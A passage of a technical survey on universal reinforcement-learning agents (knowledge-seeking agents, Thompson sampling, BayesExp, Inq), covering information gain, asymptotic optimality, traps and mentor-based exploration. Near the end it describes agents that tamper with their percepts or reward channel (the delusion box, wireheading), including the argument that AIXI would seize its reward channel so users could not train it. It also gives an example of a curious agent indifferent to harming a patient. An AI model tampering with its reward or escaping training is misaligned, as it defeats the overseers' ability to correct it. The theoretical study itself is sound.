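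The third agent is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appears in its expected utility. It is information-seeking because its utility is information gain, the decrease in the entropy of its beliefs about which environment is true. Over several steps, the total gain is the initial entropy minus the final entropy. Without discounting, an agent that starts with 3 bits of uncertainty can therefore gain at most 3 bits over its lifetime, whereas the total surprise it can collect has no limit.

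### Expected information gain

To choose an action, the information-seeking agent averages the information gain over the percepts that might follow:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_e \xi(e)\bigl[\mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\cdot\mid e})\bigr].$$

Bayes' rule says that $\xi(e)\,w_{\nu\mid e} = w_\nu\,\nu(e)$. If we write out both entropies, apply this rule to the second one, and use the fact that each hypothesis's percept probabilities sum to 1, we get

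$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\bigl[\log_2 w_{\nu\mid e} - \log_2 w_\nu\bigr].$$

By Bayes' rule again, the ratio $w_{\nu\mid e}/w_\nu$ equals $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[\mathrm{IG}] = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)} = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the hypothesis $\nu$ from the mixture. It is the expected excess log-loss from predicting with $\xi$ when $\nu$ is true, which the dominance theorem bounds in Solomonoff induction. While the goal in prediction is to keep this excess small, the information-seeking agent looks for actions where it is still large, which are the actions whose consequences the hypotheses disagree about most.

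If we split the logarithm in the identity, the expected surprise separates into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi) + \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu).$$

The left side is what the Shannon agent maximizes. The first sum on the right is the expected information gain, and the second is noise, the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. If the hypotheses are deterministic, the noise term is zero, so the Shannon and information-seeking agents maximize the same quantity, as Leike points out. In a noisy environment, they can behave very differently.

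### Noise that looks like news

Suppose an agent has three levers. Lever 1 always shows 0 or always shows 1, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Lever 2 shows one of eight symbols, chosen at random each time, and the agent knows this. Lever 3 shows what lever 1 would show, but is wrong one time in ten.

| Expected result of one pull | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square utility | −0.50 | −0.125 | −0.50 |
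| Surprise (bits) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise (bits) | 0 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |

The Square and Shannon agents pull lever 2 and learn nothing from it, while the information-seeking agent pulls lever 1 and resolves the only uncertainty.

Planning further ahead doesn't help the Shannon agent. Ten pulls of lever 2 have an expected surprise of 30 bits, and replacing one of them with a pull of lever 1 lowers the total to 28. In an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent may mistake noise for information, get addicted to it, and stare at a detuned television screen forever.

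A single percept can have negative information gain, although the expected gain is never negative. After one reading from lever 3, the odds are 9 to 1 and the agent's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47. A second reading has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits, because it will probably confirm what the agent already believes. If it contradicts the first reading, the odds return to even and the information gain is −0.53 bits.

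These diminishing returns fit Orseau's expectation that the information-seeking agent would not be a "monomaniac". He thought the agent would leave one source of information for a while, explore elsewhere, and return later.

### What the agents provably learn

The theorems about these agents use two senses of learning. The first is strong asymptotic optimality with surprise or information gain in place of reward, which means that the agent comes arbitrarily close to the best possible rate of discovery from the histories it reaches. The second is correctly predicting what would follow from actions the agent does not take.

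Orseau's 2011 paper proves that its agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which determine how far ahead the agent looks at each age. According to the interview, this agent works only in deterministic environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, credit the later papers by Orseau and colleagues with proving that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Aslanides states that the information-seeking agent has this property in general environments.

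*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the information-seeking agent to deal with noise. The definition works for any countable class of environments, including the class of all stochastic computable environments, and any prior. The paper proves that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

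The identity for information gain explains the difference. Suppose the agent's prior has an entropy of 3 bits and future information is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The agent expects to gain at most 3 bits over its life. Each gain counts fully towards the value at its own step, 0.9 times towards the value one step earlier, 0.81 times two steps earlier, and so on, for a total of at most 10 times. The expected sum of the values over all steps is therefore at most 30 bits, so the value must tend to 0. Since the agent follows the best policy for gaining information, eventually no policy offers more than a negligible amount.

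No term in the identity is negative, so the true environment's term can't exceed the whole sum. For every policy $\pi$, whether or not the agent follows it,

$$w_\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi\,\|\,\xi^\pi) \le V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}} \le V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}},$$

where the divergence now compares predictions about the discounted future. The right side tends to 0, and with probability 1 the true environment's weight $w_\mu$ stays above some positive number. Hence the gap between the agent's predictions and the truth tends to 0 for every policy. Faced with the lever and the button of the earlier example, the information-seeking agent would pull the lever, since a pull has an expected information gain of 0.17 bits and a press of the button has none.

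This argument needs a prior with finite entropy, but the universal weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ fall off so slowly that their entropy is infinite. Leike warns that the total information gain may then fail to converge over an unlimited future, and suggests discounting or a prior with finite entropy as remedies. The problem does not arise over a fixed number of steps if one starts from the divergence formula, because finitely many percepts can carry only a finite amount of information.

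An agent can learn in either sense without identifying the true program. Aslanides explains that the most general classes always contain hypotheses the agent can't falsify. One is that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. When Tuesday passes, a hypothesis with a later date takes its place. The guarantee also applies only from the histories the agent reaches. If the agent burns a book without reading it, it may never learn what the book contained.

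### An agent that mistakes silence for knowledge

The derivation of the identity assumed that each hypothesis's percept probabilities sum to 1, but this is false for the universal mixture because of its semimeasure loss. Leike and Hutter show that the entropy-seeking agent can then fail even when neither hypothesis has noisy percepts.

In their example, an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses and cares only about the next percept. After action $\alpha$, a percept arrives with probability 0.1, and otherwise the environment ends. The percept is 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, so it would show which hypothesis is true. After action $\beta$, the percept is 0 with probability 0.5 under both hypotheses, and otherwise the environment ends.

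The mixture gives 0 and 1 a probability of 0.05 each after $\alpha$, so the entropy value of that action is $2 \times 0.05 \times \log_2 20 \approx 0.432$. The value of $\beta$ is $0.5 \times \log_2 2 = 0.5$. The agent prefers $\beta$, although it can learn nothing from it, because the entropy value counts uncertainty about whether any percept will arrive as knowledge to be gained.

Solomonoff's rescaling fixes the problem in this example by making the probabilities sum to 1. The two percepts after $\alpha$ then have probability 0.5 each, so $\alpha$ is worth 1 bit, while the 0 after $\beta$ is certain, so $\beta$ is worth nothing. Leike and Hutter therefore use the rescaled mixture to define both agents.

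### The gridworld experiments

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared the three agents in simulated mazes. Each maze was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, and the agent started in the top left corner. At each step it could move in one of four directions or stand still, and observe only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. The researchers scored the knowledge-seeking agents by the fraction of the maze they had explored, averaged over 50 runs.

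The agents used two much smaller models in place of the universal mixture. In the location model, the agent knew the whole layout except which of the 100 tiles had the dispenser. In the tile model, it was also unsure about the walls and about the number, position and reward rates of the dispensers. The agents started with a uniform prior. At each step, they planned by simulating 600 possible futures, looking six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

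The planning algorithm needs the lowest and highest possible utility as inputs. For the Square agent these are −1 and 0. If negative gains are ignored, information gain lies between 0 and the entropy of the prior, which is 6.6 bits for 100 equally likely tiles. The Shannon agent's surprise grows without limit as the probability of a percept approaches 0, so the experimenters had to choose an upper limit arbitrarily. Part of that agent's performance may reflect this choice.

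In the location model, the agent knows the whole environment once it finds the dispenser. After that, the only remaining surprise comes from the dispenser's random rewards, at 0.81 bits per step, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed there to keep receiving it. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so all actions were equally good to it. It explored slightly more of the maze than the other two, but only because it broke ties at random.

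All three agents explored more in the tile model, where there is more to learn, and the information-seeking agent did so by a considerable margin. In the run the paper illustrates, it found the dispenser by step 36 and then ignored it. By step 440 it had discovered over 90 percent of the maze and was still gaining information by revisiting tiles, which improved its estimates of how often each tile gives a reward. The reward-maximizing agent effectively stopped exploring around step 150 in both models.

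The experiments agree with the theory about noise, but they test short-sighted approximations. Their discount factor gives an effective horizon of 299 steps, about 50 times as far as these agents could plan. The tile model also gave the agents a good deal of knowledge about mazes. The 90 percent figure comes from a single run, chosen as an illustration.

### Information gain as an exploration bonus

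An agent that ignores rewards is of limited use for getting a task done, so later work has mostly combined information gain with a reward. Lattimore's BayesExp, for example, adds bursts of information-seeking to AIXI. A simpler method is to increase the reward at every step by the expected information gain multiplied by a constant $\beta$.

In the example with the lever and the button, an agent that counts only the next reward prefers the button's certain 0.44 to the lever's expected 0.41. With the bonus, it pulls the lever if $0.17\beta$ exceeds the difference of 0.03, which requires a $\beta$ above about 0.18. If the first pull fails, the expected reward of another pull falls to 0.32 and its information gain to 0.11 bits, so the agent tries again only if $\beta$ is above about 1.1. Someone has to choose $\beta$, the amount of reward a bit of information is worth, and that choice determines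 how many times the lever can fail before the agent switches to the button.

Practical systems can only approximate the information gain. VIME (Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a neural network to predict the environment and keeps an approximate probability distribution over the network's parameters. Its exploration bonus is the divergence between this distribution after an observation and before it. Aslanides and colleagues observed that most leading systems at the time still explored by choosing a random action some fraction of the time. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) estimates information gain from the disagreement among several learned models and adds it to the reward in robot control tasks. For the simple case of slot machines, Sukhija and colleagues prove that the average regret per step tends to 0.

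An agent can also use information gain to decide when to let somebody else act. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that an agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment has to explore so thoroughly that, under an assumption about the true environment, it will end up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose an agent that instead explores by handing control to a mentor, with a probability that depends on the information it expects to gain. This provides some protection against traps but gives up the original aim of doing without a teacher.

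### Is knowledge an objective goal?

Besides autonomy, Orseau gives other reasons for making knowledge the goal. In the interview with Muehlhauser, he argues that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment but cannot fake knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would put there. He suspects, without being certain, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property. The entropy-seeking agent may be an exception, because Orseau allows that its addiction to noise could count as self-delusion. He also sees a philosophical benefit in believing well and acting well becoming the same thing.

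Aslanides makes the more qualified claim that knowledge is objective up to a choice of hypothesis class and prior. The choice of prior affects what an agent explores. Suppose an agent gives odds of 999 to 1 that lever 1 always shows 0. Its uncertainty about the lever is only 0.011 bits, so it will first perform almost any other experiment on which its beliefs are less settled. If those odds came from a badly chosen prior, the agent may overlook for a long time what another agent would investigate first.

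The hypothesis class determines what counts as noise. Pulling lever 2 gives the agent no information if the lever's symbols are random under every hypothesis. If the class also contains programs that would generate particular sequences of symbols, each pull rules out some of them and is therefore informative. The class of all computable environments contains many such programs, so a universal information-seeking agent should spend some time on the detuned television before most of its belief moves to hypotheses under which the picture is random.

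Even so, a bad prior does less lasting damage to a knowledge-seeking agent than to AIXI. Suppose the agent has the dogmatic prior that makes AIXI obey a foolish policy, and the threatened punishment is a single percept that repeats forever. Even if the agent is 99 percent sure the threat is real, it has a reason to disobey, because one disobedient action can reveal whether the threat is real, for an expected information gain of up to 0.08 bits. The agent loses little by being punished, because if the threat is real, obeying would teach it nothing more either. In a case like this, the prior affects the order in which the agent learns things more than what it eventually knows.

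None of this gives the agent a reason to avoid harm. Suppose an agent can settle a question about a drug by either taking a blood sample or giving a patient a dangerous dose. It is indifferent if both experiments yield 1 bit of information, and prefers the dangerous dose if that yields 1.01 bits. A designer could add a penalty for harm, but would then have to define harm in terms of the agent's percepts or its model of the world, the problem knowledge-seeking was supposed to avoid.

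The knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to protect its ability to learn. Orseau and colleagues prove that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Orseau contrasts it with an agent that wants to predict all possible futures, which might enter a trap where every observation is the same because its predictions there would be perfect. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a trap because it can learn nothing there.

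This protection is strongest when the agent already knows where the trap is. Suppose it thinks that a door has an even chance of leading to a trap, that going through would show whether it does, and that there are 10 bits to learn elsewhere. Going through at once has an expected gain of $1 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6$ bits. Learning everything else first and then going through yields $10 + 1 = 11$ bits. Without discounting, the agent therefore goes through the door last, when being trapped would no longer stop it from learning anything else.

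## Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq: exploring enough to learn the best policy

AIXI may stay with a mediocre lever forever because it explores only when it expects exploring to gain it reward. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq are Bayesian agents that also pursue reward but explore more than AIXI. In every computable environment, each does about as well in the long run as any agent could from the situation it has reached. A bad prior can delay this but not prevent it. To learn enough, the agents have to test possibilities that a cautious agent would avoid, including possible traps.

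### Strong and weak optimality

Asymptotic optimality concerns the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best value that any policy could still achieve from the same history. The strong version requires this gap to tend to 0 with probability 1. The weak version requires only the average gap over all past steps to tend to 0, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to 0. Leike also uses a third version, optimality in mean, which requires the expected gap to tend to 0. This also allows serious mistakes to continue forever, but the probability of making one at each step must tend to 0 over time. Strong optimality implies the other two, and neither of those implies the other.

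In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, provided that the discount function is computable. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, three downs in a row account for 27 percent of the remaining discount weight, so the value at the start of such a run is at most about 0.36, well below the optimal value of 0.5. After some step $T$, a strongly optimal policy therefore never goes down three times in a row.

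A second environment behaves identically until step $T$. From then on, the third down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down. The policy never receives a percept that distinguishes the two environments, so its value stays at or below 0.5, while going down from the current step on would be worth 0.81. For general discount functions, the proof uses a run of downs that covers just over a quarter of the remaining discount weight, and the policy's value is then at least 1/4 below the optimal value at every late step.

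A random policy can avoid this problem by exploring at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the policy explores infinitely often, but at late steps the chance of exploring is too small to lower its value much.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that every computable deterministic policy fails even the weak standard. An environment can run the policy's program and give reward 0 for the action the policy would choose and reward 1 for any other. They also show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for far-sighted agents with discount weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$. At step 1,000, half of such an agent's remaining weight lies after step 2,000. To find a reward that appears only after a very long run of some action, the agent may have to explore from step 1,000 to step 2,000, and later from 10,000 to 20,000. By the end of each run, it has spent half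 of all its steps on that run, so its average performance keeps falling short of the optimum.

For geometric discounting, they construct an agent that is weakly optimal in deterministic environments. The agent has a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were the true one. At each step $t$, it also has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps. With natural logarithms, it explores for only about 100 of its first million steps, but its bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon.

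### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for problems like choosing among slot machines. In Leike's version for general environments, the agent draws a hypothesis with probability equal to the hypothesis's current weight. It follows the optimal policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, then draws again from its updated beliefs. The $\varepsilon$ that defines the horizon shrinks over time, so each horizon covers a larger share of the remaining discount weight.

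In the earlier two-lever example, lever A always pays 0.5, and lever B either always pays 1 (with probability 0.4) or always pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each phase lasts 29 steps. In each phase, with probability 0.4, the agent draws the hypothesis that B pays 1 and therefore pulls B.

Suppose B gives a reward of 0 and the agent can return to A. AIXI returns after one pull, so its attempt is worth 0.45. Thompson sampling keeps to its plan until the phase ends, so its attempt is worth $0.5 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.02$. After that it never draws the refuted hypothesis again. Committing to a plan loses reward here, but some rewards appear only after a long run of the right actions, and an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would rarely complete such a run.

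Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean under any discount function. In a deterministic environment, the agent can draw three kinds of hypothesis. Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others overestimate the reward their policies will earn, and following those policies refutes them. The rest underestimate the available reward, and following their own policies may never reveal the error. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent keeps drawing hypotheses with good policies. It then receives more reward than the underestimating hypotheses allow, which refutes them.

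When rewards are random, a disappointing result may be bad luck, and Leike's proof takes a different route. The agent's predictions about its own future become accurate, so the hypotheses that keep an appreciable weight come to agree about what it will see. Since the agent may draw any of these hypotheses and follow its optimal policy, they must also agree about the results of each other's policies. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\rho$ the hypothesis drawn, and $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ their optimal policies. Then

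$$V^{\pi_\mu}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi_\mu}_{\rho} \le V^{\pi_\rho}_{\rho} \approx V^{\pi_\rho}_{\mu}.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. The policy the agent follows is therefore nearly as good in the true environment as the best policy.

Committing to a plan also prevents strong optimality. In Leike's counterexample, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and for every $k$ there is a hypothesis that taking another action twice in a row after step $k$ leads to a reward of 1. Failed attempts never refute the hypotheses with a larger $k$, so the agent keeps trying. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best move after the first of the two steps is to turn back, which is worth 0.45, but the agent continues, which is worth at most 0.405. This gap of at least 0.045 recurs forever, though less and less often.

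Leike leaves open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. Aslanides and colleagues describe it as weakly optimal, but the paper they rely on, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), proves convergence in mean.

The guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true environment some weight. The dogmatic prior described earlier can make AIXI follow a bad policy forever. Under that prior, Thompson sampling draws a hypothesis without the threat of punishment in about one phase in a hundred, so it eventually tests whether the threat is real.

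This persistence can greatly reduce the agent's reward. In the earlier example of 101 slot machines, AIXI rightly stays with the one that pays 0.95, but Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others on average, because every hypothesis recommends one of them.

### BayesExp

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, switches between AIXI and the information-seeking agent. At each decision, the agent calculates the largest information gain it could expect within an effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls towards 0, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one reward-maximizing action and checks again.

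A prior with finite entropy limits how much time the agent spends exploring. Suppose the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty and the threshold has fallen to 0.05 bits. Every exploration phase so far had an expected gain of more than 0.05 bits, so under the agent's prior the expected number of phases is at most $3/0.05 = 60$. At 29 steps each, 60 phases take 1,740 steps, less than 2 percent of the first 100,000. In the true environment, the expected number of phases is at most $1/w$ times as large, where $w$ is that environment's prior weight.

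Between exploration phases, the agent has little left to learn about any policy, so its estimates are nearly correct and the action with the highest estimated value is nearly the best. BayesExp is therefore weakly optimal if the effective horizon divided by the threshold grows more slowly than the agent's age. A suitable threshold exists whenever the effective horizon itself grows more slowly than age.

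BayesExp explores more widely than Thompson sampling. Suppose there is a third lever, and the agent knows that it always gives the same reward, either 0.1 or 0.3. Thompson sampling never pulls this lever because it is not the best choice under any hypothesis. BayesExp pulls it once the threshold is low enough, because the agent learns which reward the lever gives, even though this doesn't help it earn more.

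### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It explores by means of expeditions. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for $m$ steps with the highest expected information gain. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including those it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

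$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V_{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain expected at the start of that expedition and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The fractions add up to 1 over all expeditions, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. A one-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/2. A two-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/12 at each step. To be sure of completing it, Inq has to select it at both steps, which happens with probability at most 1/144. Inq never commits to an expedition and will most likely go back to earning reward after the first step, so an expedition does not lower its value the way a Thompson sampling phase does.

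Exploration fades because the agent's total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. Suppose an $m$-step expedition has probability $\rho$ at each step. Inq completes it with probability at least $\rho^m$ and then gains $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ on average. Since $\rho \le \eta V_{\mathrm{IG}}$, the expected gain is at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$. Summed over every $m$th step, so that expeditions do not overlap, these gains must be finite, so $\rho$ must tend to 0. This can only happen if the expected gain from even the most informative expedition also tends to 0. Inq then predicts the next $m$ steps correctly under every policy and almost always takes the action it considers best.

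The universal weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ have infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ with a small positive $\varepsilon$. They also need a bounded effective horizon, because the predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps but might not over a horizon that keeps growing. They tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They add that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all of these environments, even if it acts randomly, so Inq is incomputable.

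| Agent | How it explores | Asymptotic optimality | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Tests one hypothesis at a time | In mean | None |
| BayesExp | Seeks information in long phases | Weak | Grows more slowly than age |
| Inq | May join or leave an expedition at any step | Strong | Bounded |

### Thompson sampling in the gridworld

Aslanides and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling in the mazes they had used for the knowledge-seeking agents. It collected less reward than the plain Bayesian agent, and its results varied widely between runs.

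One reason was the location model, in which the agent is unsure only about which tile has the dispenser. The optimal policy for any single hypothesis is to walk to one tile and wait there, and Thompson sampling waits for a full planning horizon of six steps. This is inefficient because the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step, so if it is on that tile, the chance of two steps without a reward is only about 6 percent.

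The other reason was that the planner looked only six steps ahead. If the agent draws a hypothesis that puts the dispenser farther away than that, none of its simulated futures reaches the reward, so it has no reason to move toward the dispenser. From the starting corner, at most 28 of the 100 tiles are within six steps. The plain Bayesian agent keeps moving because its mixture shifts weight to the unvisited tiles as the agent rules out the visited ones.

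Thompson sampling takes less computation because it plans with a single hypothesis instead of the whole mixture. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per action and a ten-step horizon, the gap narrowed. The result is therefore better evidence about short-sighted planning than about the theorem, which applies in the limit to an agent that plans perfectly.

The tests of Inq support the same conclusion. On 10-by-10 grids, Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On 20-by-20 grids, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues explain that Thompson sampling acts randomly whenever the dispenser's sampled location is out of range. These mazes contain no traps, so an agent that explores them risks only losing time.

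### The good lever and the trap

Now suppose the agent can never leave lever B after pulling it. AIXI then stays with A. Thompson sampling draws the favourable hypothesis with probability 0.4 in every phase, and pulling A doesn't change that probability. The chance that it still hasn't pulled B after ten phases is $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$. Inq will probably pull B sooner. One pull would reveal which hypothesis is true and provide 0.97 bits of information, so with $\eta = 1$ Inq pulls B with probability at least 1/2 at each step.

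| | Reward per step in the end | Best still possible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, B pays 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AIXI, B pays 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, B pays 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling, B pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thompson sampling finds the good lever if there is one and otherwise ends up in the trap. It is asymptotically optimal in both cases, because no policy could do better once in the trap. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it falls short in the case where B gives a reward of 1. But under the beliefs that both agents share, Thompson sampling with 29-step phases has an initial expected value of about 0.46, below AIXI's 0.50.

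### Recoverability and regret

Regret, the undiscounted reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, would distinguish the two agents. The trapped agent's regret grows by 0.5 per step forever. No agent can keep its regret per step close to 0 in every environment with traps, so Leike adds a condition on the environment.

An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\mu}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\Bigr| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

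The first expectation is over histories generated by the optimal policy $\pi_\mu$, and the second is over histories generated by some other policy $\pi$. Even if the worst possible policy has acted until step $t$, the optimal policy must be able to take over and recover nearly all the value.

Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its regret per step tends to 0. Such a policy eventually does nearly as well as possible from its own histories, and recoverability makes these histories nearly as good a starting point as those of the best policy. The theorem also requires positive discount weights that never increase and a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. These conditions let Leike convert small gaps in discounted value into small gaps in average reward.

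Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discounting as well as on the environment. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps without reward to get back to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. At a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 88 percent of the value whenever it makes this walk, so the environment is not recoverable. Leike suggests weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the horizon grows slowly. The agent then loses about 10 percent of the value if it makes the same walk at step 10,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. Thompson sampling's guarantee covers a growing horizon, unlike Inq's, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret here.

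Sublinear regret does not imply strong optimality. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an agent pulls the bad one only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses only 20 units of reward in its first million steps, but at each of those pulls its value is at least 0.1 below the best at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent in a recoverable environment can also waste any finite number of steps, even its first million, and still meet both standards. Leike considers guarantees with a definite rate impossible in this general setting without further assumptions.

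### Trying everything

In environments that are not recoverable, the danger is not limited to a single lever. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is strongly optimal in all environments with computable probabilities. Their one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven, is that with probability 1 the value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 over time, though single rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often. Under this assumption, they prove that with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

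An event remains accessible if following some computable plan for a fixed number of steps from a recurring situation brings about the event with at least a fixed positive probability. The situation must recur infinitely often, and a program must be able to recognize it. For a weakly optimal agent, the result is slightly weaker, because the situation must recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

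The proof shows that the agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it carried out some plan in a recurring situation only five times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent completes the plan a sixth time, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart. In the second one, whenever the agent is one step away from completing the plan again, the best possible value is 1, but the agent's value stays below that by a fixed amount, so it isn't strongly optimal there. The full proof extends this from one-step plans to longer ones, a step at a time.

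Now suppose the event is the agent's destruction, and each attempt at a certain plan causes it with a probability of 1 percent. The agent survives 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 0.00004. It can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to do so.

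That label is questionable, because destruction also becomes inaccessible if the agent's surroundings become so safe that every plan's chance of destroying it tends to 0, and this need not make the agent less capable in other respects. But an agent that keeps trying every plan has little reason to expect its surroundings to become that safe before one of the plans destroys it. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will also make every discovery that remains accessible.

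Without the No Heaven assumption, an agent could stop exploring once it correctly recognized that its rewards were near-perfect. The existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even then, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that the result applies to these agents even without the assumption. They consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable by comparison.

### Pessimism, delegation and mentors

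An agent can avoid some traps by being pessimistic. One proposal that Cohen and colleagues review is an agent that considers a range of plausible environments and maximizes its expected reward in the worst of them. With the permanent version of lever B, the worst case is 0, so this agent stays with A and gives up asymptotic optimality. But for every action there is some computable environment in which that action is fatal, so if the agent considered all of them, every action would look equally bad. It therefore has to ignore environments below some level of plausibility, and the prior again determines which dangers it overlooks.

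Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning relies on an advisor instead. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, the agent takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the advisor take that action there. If the advisor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. The result applies to fully observable environments with finitely many states. In the general setting a history never repeats, so the agent would never have seen the advisor act in exactly the same situation.

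For the general case, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, the agent that hands control to a mentor when it explores. It has a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both have finite entropy, and the second must give positive weight to the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a bounded effective horizon, Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to 0. In a simple simulated environment with a trap-like structure and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

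Cohen and colleagues prefer to have the mentor veto dangerous actions where the mentor can recognize them, because this would interfere less. They designed Mentee for cases where the mentor cannot. A person may never carry out a complicated, disastrous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to recognize the danger when an agent starts on it. If the mentor does all the exploring, the agent does not try such sequences out of curiosity. It could still start one because it expects a high reward, so its safety still depends on its prior whenever it acts by itself.

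## The delusion box: agents that can alter what they observe

Unlike the agents described so far, a real machine can often tamper with its own percepts. A robot, for example, may cover its camera or overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what four universal agents would do with a device that makes such changes easy. They concluded that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would come to rely on it, using it to satisfy their utility functions without doing what their designers intended.

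Hibbard describes the device as, in a sense, a formal version of wireheading. The term comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued, before Ring and Orseau, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not train it through that channel.

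### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The part $a^e_t$ is an ordinary action in the inner environment, and $d_t$ is a program for the box, so the agent observes

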